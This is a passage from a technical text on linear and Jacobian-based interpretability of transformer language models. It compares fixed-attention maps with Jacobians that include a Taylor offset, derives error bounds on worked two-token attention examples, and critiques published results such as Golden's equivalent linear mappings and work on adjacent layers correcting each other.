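with $\pi_j$ computed from $x_j$ and $\pi_i'$ from $u_i$. Deleting the projections, the query and key terms in $H_{ij}^h$ and the $W_{\text{gate}}$ term in $D_i$ turns this into the fixed-attention block $L_{ij}$.

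Even a full Jacobian lacks the query-key path when the input is a single token. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes exact Jacobians of individual layers, 4,096 by 4,096 for Llama and OLMo, by passing one token's activation alone through each layer. With only one position to attend to, the attention weight is always 1 and the covariance is zero. These matrices therefore include the derivatives of normalisation and the MLP but do not show how a change in the input redirects attention.

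By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a stack of layers is the product $J^{(N)} \cdots J^{(2)}J^{(1)}$, where each factor is evaluated at the activations the reference input produces at that layer. Expanding the product gives one term per path, as it did for fixed attention, but some paths now enter a later head through its query or key. In the induction-head example, the first-layer head that writes into the keys now has its own term. That term is accurate only for small changes, because every factor is a derivative at one point. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) give the same caveat in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* about Jacobians from a middle layer to the end of a language model.

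### The offset in a Taylor expansion

The first-order Taylor expansion of a layer around its reference input is

$$F(\mathbf{x}) \approx F(\mathbf{x}^*) + J(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}^*) = J\mathbf{x} + b, \qquad b = F(\mathbf{x}^*) - J\mathbf{x}^*.$$

If the layer is smooth at $\mathbf{x}^*$, the error shrinks with the square of the deviation from $\mathbf{x}^*$. The expansion is an affine map that is exact at $\mathbf{x}^*$. Its offset $b$ is distinct from the model's bias terms and is generally present even in models without them.

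The earlier hidden unit $\mathrm{SiLU}(z_1)\,z_2$ outputs 5.285 at $(2, 3)$, where its derivatives are 3.272 with respect to $z_1$ and 1.762 with respect to $z_2$. Multiplying the derivatives by the inputs and adding gives $6.545 + 5.285 = 11.829$, more than twice the output, and the offset of $-6.545$ corrects the excess. Golden found the same mismatch in whole Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, where multiplying the ordinary Jacobians by the input embeddings did not give the output embeddings.

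Gradient times input, a common attribution method, ignores the offset. For a scalar output $f$, such as one logit, the score of token $i$ is $x_i^\top\, \partial f/\partial x_i$, and the scores sum to $f$ only when the offset is zero.

### Euler's theorem

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions tells us when that happens. A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if $f(\lambda x) = \lambda^k f(x)$ for every $\lambda > 0$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\lambda$ and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives

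$$\nabla f(x)^\top x = k\, f(x).$$

The converse also holds for continuously differentiable functions, the setting of the theorem in *Sobolev Independence Criterion* (2019). For these functions, gradient times input therefore equals the output at every input if and only if the function is homogeneous of degree 1.

ReLU networks without biases have degree 1. Doubling the input of a linear layer doubles its output, and $\max(0, \lambda z) = \lambda \max(0, z)$, so the property holds through any number of layers. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, use this argument to show that such a network equals its gradient times its input. They treat any biases as additional inputs with their own scores, so that the input and bias scores together sum to the output. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural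 Networks*, extend the result to other piecewise linear activations. The result holds because scaling the input never moves a unit from one linear piece to another.

Transformer components mostly have another degree or none:

| Component | Degree | Jacobian times input |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer or ReLU, no bias | 1 | the output |
| RMSNorm | 0 | zero |
| Product of two linear features | 2 | twice the output |
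| Attention head without softmax | 3 | three times the output |
| SiLU at $t = 2$ | none | 2.18 (output 1.76) |
| Attention head with softmax | none | the output plus a covariance term |

Softmax attention is not homogeneous of any order, because multiplying all the scores by the same factor makes the weights more or less concentrated, which changes the output by an amount that depends on the values. Golden describes SiLU as homogeneous of order 1, but this is true only when its sigmoid factor is held constant.

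Degree 0 has an awkward consequence for layers that normalise before attention. Doubling every residual-stream vector leaves all the normalised vectors unchanged, and hence everything that the heads add. By Euler's theorem, the Jacobian of the heads' total contribution gives zero when multiplied by the input. The Jacobian of the attention sublayer (the residual stream plus the heads) therefore returns $x_i$ alone, with nothing from the heads. The same happens in the MLP sublayer, where the product is $u_i$. (The tiny constant in the denominator makes these results very slightly inexact.)

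### Where gradient times input loses the total

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of analysis to each component of a transformer. They expressed gradient times input as a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass an output score backward through a network and divide it among the inputs. Each component should satisfy conservation, meaning that the scores of its inputs sum to the scores of its outputs. They found that attention heads and LayerNorm violate this rule badly.

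The covariance formula shows what goes wrong in the head. Multiplying the Jacobian by the input amounts to setting $d\hat x_j = \hat x_j$ at every position. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so both contribute and $ds_{ij} = 2s_{ij}$. The result is

$$\sum_m H_{im}\,\hat x_m = o_i + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a_i}\big(W_{OV}\hat x,\; s_i\big).$$

The value path alone gives the correct total, and the query-key path adds twice the covariance between the values and the scores. In the two-position example, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 imply that the first score is 0.847 below the second. The additional term is $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 3 \times (-0.847) = -1.07$, which reduces the total from 1.9 to 0.83. Ali and colleagues expect such covariances to be common, since the scores are computed from the same vectors as the values. They state the result for centred inputs and scores, but the formula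 does not need that assumption because both extra terms in their proof are already covariances.

For LayerNorm, leaving aside its learned scale and offset, they derive

$$\sum_i \mathcal{R}(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\,\sum_i \mathcal{R}(y_i),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the attribution score and $\epsilon$ is the small constant under the square root. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, about one hundred-thousandth of the total survives. This is the degree-0 case again: lengthening the input hardly changes the output, so the derivatives in that direction are almost zero.

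They restore conservation in both components by detaching the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominators before computing gradient times input, which also gave better results in their input-removal tests. Apart from its treatment of the MLP, the resulting map is the fixed-attention map. *LibraGrad* (2024) extends this method to gated MLPs by discarding the derivative of the nonlinear gate and halving the gradient through each branch of a SwiGLU unit. Each branch then receives half of the unit's output, whereas Golden's rule assigns all of it to $W_{\text{up}}$.

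When conservation fails, the Jacobian still describes small changes accurately, but without its offset it does not divide up the output. A researcher who wants to divide the output has to add something that the derivatives do not supply.

### What it costs

A backward pass computes $J^\top w$ for one vector $w$. A single pass therefore gives the gradient of one logit with respect to every input token, which is all that gradient times input requires. Detaching terms makes the pass faster because the software computes fewer derivatives. On a dataset of film reviews, Ali and colleagues measured 0.017 seconds per example for ordinary gradient times input and 0.012 seconds with attention weights and denominators detached.

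Computing the full matrix takes one backward pass per output dimension. In Llama 3.2 3B, that means 3,072 passes for one output position and 24,576 for all eight positions of an eight-token text. Each pass covers all the input tokens. The fixed-attention matrix requires the same number of passes. Maiorca and colleagues avoided building the matrix by using Hutchinson's estimator, which estimates the size of a Jacobian block from its products with random vectors. They found that this still took a lot of computation when comparing many models, so for those comparisons they used only the gradient of the log-probability of the actual next token.

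Predicting the effect of one change requires only the Jacobian-vector product $J\delta$, which forward-mode differentiation computes without a backward pass. Liu, Golatkar and Soatto (2023), in *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal*, derive the formulas for attention, LayerNorm, linear layers and GELU. (The printed GELU formula has the normal distribution's cumulative function where its density should be.) Each layer receives the activation and its small change and passes both on, so one modified forward pass is enough, and it takes compute of the same order as the original pass. They linearise with respect to the weights in order to fine-tune models, but the same formulas also work for changes in the input. Adding $J\delta$ to the output at the reference input gives the affine prediction for $\mathbf{x}^* + \delta$ without computing the offset separately.

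## What theory says about error near and far from the reference input

The fixed-attention map and the affine map built from the Jacobian give the same output at the reference input but diverge as soon as the input changes. A single attention head with two numbers as input is enough to show how.

### A two-token example

Suppose a layer consists of one head, with no normalisation, MLP or residual connection. Each token is a single number, every weight matrix is the number 1, and the reference input is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$. At position 2 the scores are $x_2x_1 = 2$ and $x_2x_2 = 4$. The attention weights and the output are therefore

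$$a_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^2} = 0.1192, \qquad a_2 = 0.8808, \qquad o = 0.1192 \times 1 + 0.8808 \times 2 = 1.8808.$$

The fixed-attention map is the row $(0.1192,\ 0.8808)$. The Jacobian adds the query and key terms, which in this example are multiples of $a_1a_2 = 0.1050$:

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial x_1} = a_1 - 2a_1a_2 = -0.0908, \qquad \frac{\partial o}{\partial x_2} = a_2 + 2a_1a_2 + a_1a_2 = 1.1958.$$

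Multiplying this row by the input gives 2.3008, so the affine map needs an offset of $-0.4200$.

The two maps give opposite signs for $x_1$'s effect. Raising $x_1$ increases position 1's contribution to the head's output at a given attention weight, but it also raises that position's score and shifts attention away from the larger token at position 2. The second effect is stronger here, and the fixed-attention map leaves it out. The table shows each map's predictions as $x_1$ changes and $x_2$ stays at 2.

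| $x_1$ | Attention on position 1 | True output | Fixed attention | Jacobian with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0180 | 1.9640 | 1.7616 | 1.9716 |
| 1 (reference) | 0.1192 | 1.8808 | 1.8808 | 1.8808 |
| 1.1 | 0.1419 | 1.8723 | 1.8927 | 1.8717 |
| 2 | 0.5000 | 2.0000 | 2.0000 | 1.7900 |
| 3 | 0.8808 | 2.8808 | 2.1192 | 1.6992 |

At $x_1 = 1.1$ the fixed-attention error is about 33 times the Jacobian's. The errors are equal when $x_1$ is a little under 1.7, and by $x_1 = 3$ the Jacobian's error is larger, at 1.18 compared with 0.76 for fixed attention. If $x_1$ falls from its reference value instead of rising, the Jacobian is more accurate at every distance, so distance from the reference input doesn't by itself favour fixed attention.

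### Why the fixed-attention error is proportional to the deviation

Let $v_j = W_{OV}\hat x_j$ be the vector that position $j$ offers the head at the new input. The head outputs $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$ with its new attention weights, while the map gives $\sum_j a_{ij}^*v_j$ with the old ones. The difference is

$$\sum_j \big(a_{ij} - a_{ij}^*\big)\,v_j,$$

which is the change in the attention weights applied to the new values. This is exact for a deviation of any size. At $x_1 = 3$ the weights have changed by $+0.7616$ and $-0.7616$ and the values are 3 and 2, which gives the error of 0.7616. At $x_1 = 2$ the error is zero, even though the attention on position 1 has risen from 0.12 to 0.50, because both positions now offer the same value.

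The weight changes sum to zero, so subtracting a common vector $c$ from every $v_j$ leaves the error unchanged. Combining this with the proof in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* that softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz gives

$$\Big\|\sum_j (a_{ij} - a_{ij}^*)\,v_j\Big\| \le \tfrac12\,\|\Delta s_i\|\,\|V_c\|,$$

where $\Delta s_i$ holds the score changes and $V_c$ has the vectors $v_j - c$ as its columns. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so it changes by

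$$\Delta s_{ij} = \delta_i^\top B\,\hat x_j^* + \hat x_i^{*\top} B\,\delta_j + \delta_i^\top B\,\delta_j,$$

with $\delta_j$ the deviation of the normalised vector at position $j$. For small deviations the first two terms dominate. Both are linear in the deviation, so the error shrinks at least in proportion to it.

The fixed-attention map's error generally shrinks no faster than the distance to the reference input, because the map omits the query-key path, $\mathrm{Cov}_{a_i}(W_{OV}\hat x,\, ds_i)$, which is the leading part of the error. In the example, this omission produces a first-order error of 0.2100 per unit change in $x_1$. The predicted error at $x_1 = 1.1$ is therefore 0.0210, and the actual error is 0.0204.

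Some directions are exceptions. If $x_1$ rises by 0.3 while $x_2$ rises by 0.2, the score gap and the attention weights hardly change. Both maps predict 2.0927, and the true output is 2.0908. Shen and Li propose the fixed-attention map as a substitute for the attention Jacobian in a learning rule, and state that it is exact when the attention weights do not depend on the input. Holding the weights constant in the calculation does not meet that condition, because the weights in an ordinary transformer still depend on the input.

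The argument extends to normalisation and gates. If a layer has the form $F(X) = A(X)X$, the error of the map computed at $X^*$ is $[A(X) - A(X^*)]X$. In a layer that normalises before attention, multiplying every residual-stream vector by 1.1 leaves the heads' contribution unchanged, but a map that holds the normalisation denominators constant predicts that it grows by 10%. The affine Jacobian map correctly predicts no growth for any positive scale factor. If every vector is set to zero in a model without biases, the heads add nothing, as the fixed map predicts, but the Jacobian map still predicts the original contribution.

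Golden acknowledges that his detached Jacobian reproduces the model's output only at the reference input. For a small enough change in the input, the Jacobian's output stays close to the model's because both are continuous, but its slope is wrong even at the reference input. "Locally linear" is therefore a weaker claim for a transformer than for a ReLU network without biases, which is exactly linear throughout a region around almost every input.

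### Why the Jacobian's error shrinks with the square

Move from $\mathbf{x}^*$ to $\mathbf{x}^* + \delta$ in a straight line. The total change in the output is the integral of the Jacobian along the line, applied to $\delta$. The affine map uses the starting Jacobian for the whole journey, so it misses

$$\int_0^1 \big[J(\mathbf{x}^* + t\delta) - J(\mathbf{x}^*)\big]\,\delta\; dt.$$

If the Jacobian changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, the bracket has norm at most $Mt\|\delta\|$, and the integral has norm at most $\tfrac12 M\|\delta\|^2$. One factor of $\|\delta\|$ comes from the distance from the reference input, and the other comes from the change in the Jacobian over that distance. The fixed-attention map has an additional error, $(L - J)\delta$, which is linear in $\delta$.

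For a deviation of 0.01 in the example, the fixed-attention error is 0.0021 and the Jacobian error is 0.000005. Making the deviation ten times larger multiplies the fixed-attention error by 9.7 and the Jacobian error by 120, close to the factors of 10 and 100 expected as the deviation approaches zero. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports a related measurement for changes to weights rather than inputs. A first-order prediction reproduced 89.7% of the changes in a model's top token at the scale used, and fewer at larger scales.

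The quadratic bound is not very useful once $\tfrac12 M\|\delta\|^2$ is as large as the output. Attention weights stay between 0 and 1, so a head's actual output is a weighted average of its current values, but a linear prediction can fall outside the range of those values. At $x_1 = 3$ the two values are 3 and 2, and the Jacobian gives a prediction of 1.70, which no attention weights could produce.

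A head's true output and its fixed-attention prediction are both weighted averages of the new values, so the prediction error cannot exceed the largest distance between any two of those values, however far the input is from the reference. This bound requires recomputing the normalisation at the new input, because the predicted values can grow without limit if the denominators are also held constant. Even when the bound holds, the fixed-attention map can be less accurate than the Jacobian, as it is for every decrease of $x_1$ in the example.

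### Saturation, and the switch that neither map predicts

The Jacobian and the fixed-attention map nearly agree when one position receives almost all the attention, and *How Smooth Is Attention?* proves a limiting version of this. If all the head's inputs are multiplied by $R$, every score is multiplied by $R^2$. The Jacobian's query-key term also gains a factor of $R^2$, but the weights on all positions except the top-scoring one decay exponentially, so the term vanishes as $R$ grows. This leaves only the value path, which is the fixed-attention map. If different tokens tie for the top score, however, attention stays divided and the Jacobian can grow as $R^2$. This limit is a simplified model of real heads, whose attention rows usually have several weights well above zero.

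Doubling the inputs of the example to $(2, 4)$ changes the fixed-attention row to $(0.0003,\ 0.9997)$ and the Jacobian row to $(-0.0023,\ 1.0037)$. The output is 3.9993, and both maps attribute almost all of it to position 2. If $x_1$ then rises from 2 to 6, attention switches to position 1 and the output becomes 5.9993, but the fixed-attention map predicts 4.0007 and the Jacobian 3.9899. Close agreement between the two maps at the reference input therefore does not show that either is accurate at the new input.

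The distance to such a switch depends on the score gap, which is $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ for two positions with weights $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the gap is 4.6. Raising the lower score by 9.2 exchanges the two weights, but the Jacobian predicts that the smaller weight rises only from 0.01 to 0.10. Small score changes hardly move the weights, so no derivative at the reference input reveals the switch. Patching in an activation from another prompt may change the scores enough to cause it.

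The softmax derivative is also small when attention is spread evenly, with norm $1/n$ for $n$ equal weights, but this does not make the two maps agree in the same way. Changing one key has little effect, but changing the query shifts all $n$ scores at once, and the covariance between these shifts and the values need not shrink as $n$ grows. The bound on a head's Jacobian in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* multiplies the softmax factor by $\|X\|^2$, which can grow with the number of tokens.

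### What the TensorLens bound establishes

Atad and colleagues do give a theoretical guarantee for their fixed-attention map away from the reference input. Writing $T_X$ for the map computed at $X$ and $\epsilon$ for the deviation, their Proposition 1 is

$$\|T_X(X+\epsilon) - F(X+\epsilon)\| \le \|T_X\|\,\|\epsilon\| + \|F(X+\epsilon) - F(X)\|.$$

The proof uses the fact that the map is exact at $X$. Since $T_X X = F(X)$, the error at $X+\epsilon$ is $T_X\epsilon - [F(X+\epsilon) - F(X)]$, and the triangle inequality gives the result. If the model has biases, the offset cancels in the same way.

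The inequality holds for any matrix that is exact at the reference input, with that matrix's norm in place of $\|T_X\|$, because those steps don't depend on attention, gates or normalisation. One such matrix is the structureless $y^*x^{*\top}/(x^{*\top}x^*)$ from earlier. Its norm is $\|y^*\|/\|x^*\|$, the smallest possible for an exact matrix, since every exact matrix must map $x^*$ to $y^*$. It therefore has the smallest bound of any exact matrix without an offset.

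An even simpler map with an offset ignores the input and always predicts $F(X)$. Its matrix is zero, so the bound reduces to its second term, which equals the map's error. The table applies the inequality to the two-token example at $x_1 = 1.1$.

| Map | Row | Proposition 1 bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention | (0.1192, 0.8808) | 0.0973 | 0.0204 |
| Jacobian with offset | (−0.0908, 1.1958) | 0.1284 | 0.0006 |
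| Matrix without layer structure | (0.3762, 0.7523) | 0.0926 | 0.0461 |
| Constant output of 1.8808 | (0, 0) | 0.0085 | 0.0085 |

The Jacobian has the largest bound but the smallest error. A constant prediction, which assumes the output does not change, also has a smaller error than the fixed-attention map here, because that map predicts a rise and the true output falls. Proposition 1 cannot rule this out, because its bound is always at least as large as the error of a constant prediction.

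Atad and colleagues argue that methods which omit some of the model's parameters generally cannot give such bounds. This is a fair objection to averaged or multiplied attention matrices, which do not reproduce the output even at $X$, but it is not a reason to prefer Atad and colleagues' map to any other that does reproduce the output there.

They also describe the proof as applying first-order approximations recursively through the layers, but the layer-by-layer part only bounds $\|T_X\|$. It multiplies one set of weight norms per layer, so the result can grow exponentially with depth. (The LayerNorm factor divides by a variance where it should divide by a standard deviation, which makes the printed bound too small if the variances exceed 1.)

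The other term, $\|F(X+\epsilon) - F(X)\|$, is unknown without running the model on the new input. For a single attention layer, *How Smooth Is Attention?* limits how fast the output can change. If the token vectors have bounded norm, the steepest slope grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt n$ for $n$ tokens. In BERT layers, the slopes measured on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* grew more slowly, at about $n^{1/4}$. Substituting such a slope limit makes the TensorLens bound computable in advance. The bound is still proportional to the deviation for every exact map, including the Jacobian, whose error is quadratic in the deviation.

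The earlier bound, based on score changes, does use the structure of attention. In the same example, with $c$ halfway between the two values, it limits the fixed-attention error to 0.064. The bound is zero whenever the scores stay the same, however much the values change.

### Decomposing an output and predicting a change

Error in predicting a new output counts against a map only if the map is meant to predict. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two purposes for explaining image classifiers. Sensitivity analysis uses the size of the gradient to explain how the output would change, while layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the output's actual value. In their example, yellow flowers partly hide a rooster in a photograph. Changing the flowers to reveal more of the bird would raise the "rooster" score, so the flowers have high sensitivity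 even though they are not evidence of a rooster.

In the two-token example, the fixed-attention map divides the output of 1.8808 into 0.1192 from position 1 and 1.7616 from position 2. The Jacobian shows that a small increase in $x_1$ lowers the output. These results are compatible because position 1 contributes a positive amount, but increasing $x_1$ reduces position 2's contribution by more than it raises position 1's.

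Removing position 1 raises the output by 0.1192, to 2, because only position 2 is left to attend to. Treating position 1's share of 0.1192 as the effect of removing it would instead give an output of 1.7616. Setting $x_1$ to zero differs from removing position 1 because a zero token still takes 1.8% of the attention, and the output is then 1.9640.

A decomposition cannot be checked by running the model, as a prediction can, because many sets of shares add up to the same output. The Jacobian's products with the two inputs are $-0.0908$ and $2.3916$, but the Jacobian does not determine how to divide the offset of $-0.4200$ between them. Dividing it equally gives shares of $-0.3008$ and $2.1816$, while assigning it all to position 2 gives $-0.0908$ and $1.9716$. Both pairs sum to 1.8808.

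Fixing the attention weights avoids the offset by assigning no attribution to whatever determines those weights. In some heads, the queries come from a separate sequence, as when a translation model attends to the source text. Ali and colleagues state that the query sequence then gets an attribution score of exactly zero, even if changing it would change where the head attends.

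## Numerical checks at and close to the reference input

In theory, a fixed-attention map reproduces a model's output exactly at the reference input. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, checked this on whole models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, and on Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a distilled DeepSeek R1. The paper is a revision of *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, which tested models as large as Llama 3.3 70B, with that model's weights quantised (rounded) to four bits.

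### Reconstructing one output vector

Golden runs a model on a prompt and records the output embedding, the final vector before unembedding. He then computes the detached Jacobian, which has one matrix per input token. He multiplies each matrix by its token's embedding, adds the products and compares the sum with the recorded vector.

| Arithmetic | Relative gap between adjacent numbers | Reconstruction error |
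|---|---|---|
| float16 | $1 \times 10^{-3}$ | about $10^{-3}$ |
| float32 | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | about $10^{-6}$ |
| float64 | $2 \times 10^{-16}$ | about $10^{-14}$ |

The error keeps falling as the arithmetic becomes more precise, like rounding error. If the map were only an approximation, the error would level off.

The float16 and float32 figures come from Golden's earlier version, which divides the standard deviation of the error by that of the output. That ratio would miss an error that shifted every entry by the same amount. The float64 figure would include such an error because it divides the length of the error vector by the length of the output vector.

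Computing the matrices for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B takes about 10 seconds on a GPU. Golden reports 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B in float64 on a GPU with 40 GB of memory. The weights alone would need about 112 GB at that precision, so he must have kept some of them off the GPU or at lower precision. For longer texts he uses Lanczos iteration, which finds the leading singular vectors without building the matrix. On Gemma 3 4B he used it to find the top 16 singular vectors for each token in texts of up to 100 tokens.

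The ordinary Jacobian multiplied by the same embeddings gives a result far from the output, and Golden presents this as the baseline that his method beats. But this baseline omits the Taylor offset, and without the offset there is no reason to expect a match in a model that is not homogeneous of degree 1. Including it would make the match exact at the reference input by definition, because the offset is the output minus the Jacobian product. Testing which map predicts better therefore requires changing the input.

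### What a match rules out

A reconstruction error at the level of rounding rules out most coding mistakes. For example, if the code detached only the sigmoid in a SwiGLU layer, the map would double that MLP's output, and the mismatch would be far larger than $10^{-6}$.

The match also means that the contributions of the input tokens add up to the whole output. Golden contrasts this with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate an activation as a combination of a few features. His map is more exact, as he claims, and needs no training, but he has to recompute it for each prompt, whereas a trained autoencoder applies to every prompt.

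The match is no evidence that the matrix correctly predicts how the model would respond to a change in the input, because many other matrices match equally well.

### Singular vectors and the words they decode to

Golden finds that each token's matrix is close to rank one. He measures this by the stable rank,

$$R = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. It equals 1 if there is only one nonzero singular value, and $d$ if all $d$ of them are equal. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Later tokens had higher values in Qwen than in Llama.

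He concludes that a few singular vectors are enough to approximate the whole computation, but the stable rank alone does not show this, because the output also depends on how much of the input lies along the leading directions. A diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.01. It maps the input $(0.05, 1)$ to $(0.5, 1)$, but its leading singular vectors alone give $(0.5, 0)$, an error of 89%. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 2% of its length along any given direction. Real token embeddings may be much better aligned with the leading directions. A direct test would reconstruct the output from the leading singular vectors alone and measure the error.

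A low rank is also poor evidence that the map has captured the model's structure. The matrix $y^*x^{*\top}/(x^{*\top}x^*)$ has a stable rank of exactly 1 and maps the single vector $x^*$ to $y^*$ just as exactly, but it is built only from those two vectors.

Golden interprets the singular vectors as words by comparing the right ones with the input embeddings and passing the left ones through the unembedding matrix. For the prompt about the bridge out of Marin, Gemma 3 4B predicts "Golden", which appears among its leading left singular vectors, as "most" does in Llama 3.2 3B. This is unsurprising if a few singular vectors dominate, because the tokens' contributions must add up to a vector that decodes to the predicted word. The right singular vectors and the weaker left ones are more informative because the reconstruction does not require them to decode to any particular word.

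Some of these weaker vectors differ between models. For the phrase "Will break", the second left singular vector decodes to words such as "confidentiality" and "promises" in Llama 3, and to "ties", "neck" and "dance" in Qwen 3. For "The broken", Qwen's second vector decodes to words that include the Chinese for a vase, a window and other breakable things. Golden infers that Qwen uses concepts shared across languages.

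His counts are lower than his general statements imply. He writes that Qwen's secondary vectors contain non-English tokens in "nearly every example", but counts 38 clear cases in 100 phrases. He also suggests that the first singular vector supplies a grammatical scaffold in both models, but 21 phrases fit that description.

The first token's matrix has the largest singular values in every model, which Golden attributes to positional information mixing with meaning. A simpler possible explanation is that heads attend heavily to the first token. This would produce the same pattern because a head's contribution to each token's matrix is proportional to its attention weight on that token.

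### Following the prediction through the layers

Golden uses the same method to compute, for each layer, a matrix that maps the input embeddings to that layer's output. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the top two singular vectors of the first ten layers are almost perpendicular to those of the last layer. The vectors begin to turn towards the last layer's at layer 11. The decoded words are unintelligible in the early layers and become readable later, a transition Golden compares to a phase change.

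In Qwen 3, "bridge", "highway" and "exit" are prominent by layer 25, and the eventual prediction, "only", becomes prominent several layers later. (Golden labels this table as Qwen 3 14B, but its word lists match the earlier version's lists for Qwen 3 8B, so one of the labels is probably wrong.) The unreadable early layers may still carry related content, because training fits the unembedding matrix to the last layer's output and earlier layers may represent the same content along other directions.

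The stable rank of the matrix from the input to each layer falls steadily with depth. Golden treats stable rank as a measure of how many dimensions the representation uses. Some fall is likely even without learned structure, because multiplying matrices tends to increase the largest singular value relative to the others. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.25, and its fifth power has a stable rank of 1.001. Repeating the measurement on an untrained model would show how much of the fall comes from training.

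Golden also uses the matrices to steer a model's output. He computes the matrix that maps the input to a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplies it by the embeddings of a different prompt, and mixes the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continues "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". He shows three such examples, which he calls pilot results, and takes them as validation that the matrix captures real meanings.

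The steering examples are weak evidence for the map, because a matrix close to rank one sends most inputs to a multiple of the same vector. Adding that vector directly, as ordinary steering does, might work just as well. The examples also show that the map predicts the model's response to a new prompt badly, since Qwen's continuation did not mention a bridge without steering.

### From "locally linear" to "pointwise linear"

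The revised paper replaces "locally linear" with "pointwise linear". The old phrase wrongly suggested that transformers are linear throughout a region around the input, as ReLU networks without biases are. The new wording corrects the description but doesn't change the result.

Golden adds that the matrix will be "extremely different" a short distance away, but he doesn't specify a distance. He doubts that this matters much, since a language model receives only the embeddings of actual tokens, not the points between them. This argument is fair for describing one prompt at a time, but it does not cover interventions, which change activations inside the network to values that may not correspond to any text.

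### Small changes to a layer's input

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured how well the Jacobian of a single layer predicts the effect of a small change. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. Let $a$ be the vector that one layer adds to the residual stream at some token, and let $b(\Delta)$ be the vector that the next layer adds at the same token when its input there changes by $\Delta$. They used changes of the form $\Delta = \alpha a$, so $\alpha = 0.1$ makes the earlier layer's contribution 10% stronger. Their error measure was

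$$\mathrm{err}(\Delta) = \frac{\|b(\Delta) - b(0) - J\Delta\|}{\|b(\Delta) - b(0)\|}.$$

They varied $\alpha$ from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ for 46 randomly selected Jacobians and judged the Jacobian a good approximation over that range. They report an error consistently around 5% for $|\alpha| < 0.1$. The values of $\alpha$ they list are 0.1 apart, so the only one inside that interval is zero, where the error formula gives 0/0. The 5% presumably describes $\alpha = \pm 0.1$ or intermediate values that they do not list.

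This measure divides by the actual change in the layer's contribution, so it is much stricter than Golden's. A map that always predicts no change scores 100%. The table gives both measures for the two-token attention head from the theoretical analysis, with $x_1$ raised from 1 to 1.1.

| Map | Error relative to the output | Error relative to the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention | 1.1% | 241% |
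| Jacobian with offset | 0.03% | 7% |
| Constant output | 0.5% | 100% |

In this example, the fixed-attention map is less accurate than predicting no change in the output. We can see this by comparing the error with the actual change. All three maps look accurate when we compare the error with the whole output.

The Jacobian's error is quadratic in $\alpha$ and the actual change is roughly linear, so the relative error, which is their ratio, should shrink in proportion to $\alpha$. A relative error of 5% at $\alpha = 0.1$ would then grow to roughly 25% at $\alpha = 0.5$ if the quadratic term still dominated. If the relative error stayed at 5% as $\alpha$ shrank, that would suggest numerical imprecision, because curvature has less effect over shorter distances.

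For a fixed-attention matrix $L$ of the same layer, the ratio would generally approach $\|(L-J)a\|/\|Ja\|$ as $\alpha$ goes to zero. Patrawala and colleagues tested only the Jacobian, and Golden's reported errors are all at the reference input, so neither work shows how large this limit is in a real layer.

### How adjacent layers cancel each other

Patrawala and colleagues needed the Jacobian to explain a pattern in what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's contribution tends to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about $-0.2$. Layers further apart do not show this opposition. GPT-2 and Phi do not show the pattern, and in OLMo 7B it emerges during pretraining.

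To test whether the later layer responds to the earlier one, they rescaled the earlier layer's contribution and reran the later layer. The later layer opposed this contribution more strongly as they increased it. They call this the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism.

They used the Jacobian to test whether the later layer opposes everything the earlier one wrote or only some of it. A small change $v$ in the later layer's input produces the response $Jv$, which opposes the change if $v^\top J v$ is negative. That quantity depends only on the symmetric part of $J$, $\bar J = \tfrac12(J + J^\top)$, so they computed the eigenvectors of $\bar J$. An eigenvalue of $-1$ means that the response cancels the change along that direction, while a positive eigenvalue means that it reinforces the change.

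The analysis covered 50 cases with correction and 50 without, using the 50 eigenvectors in each case along which the earlier contribution was largest. The eigenvalues clustered around $-1$ and $0.5$ in the cases with correction, and around 0 in the others. When there is correction, the later layer therefore cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens others, rather than reducing them all uniformly. But the 50 directions account for only a little over 15% of the earlier contribution's variance, so the analysis leaves out most of that contribution.

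Using the symmetric part also hides some of what the layer does. Suppose that in two dimensions

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

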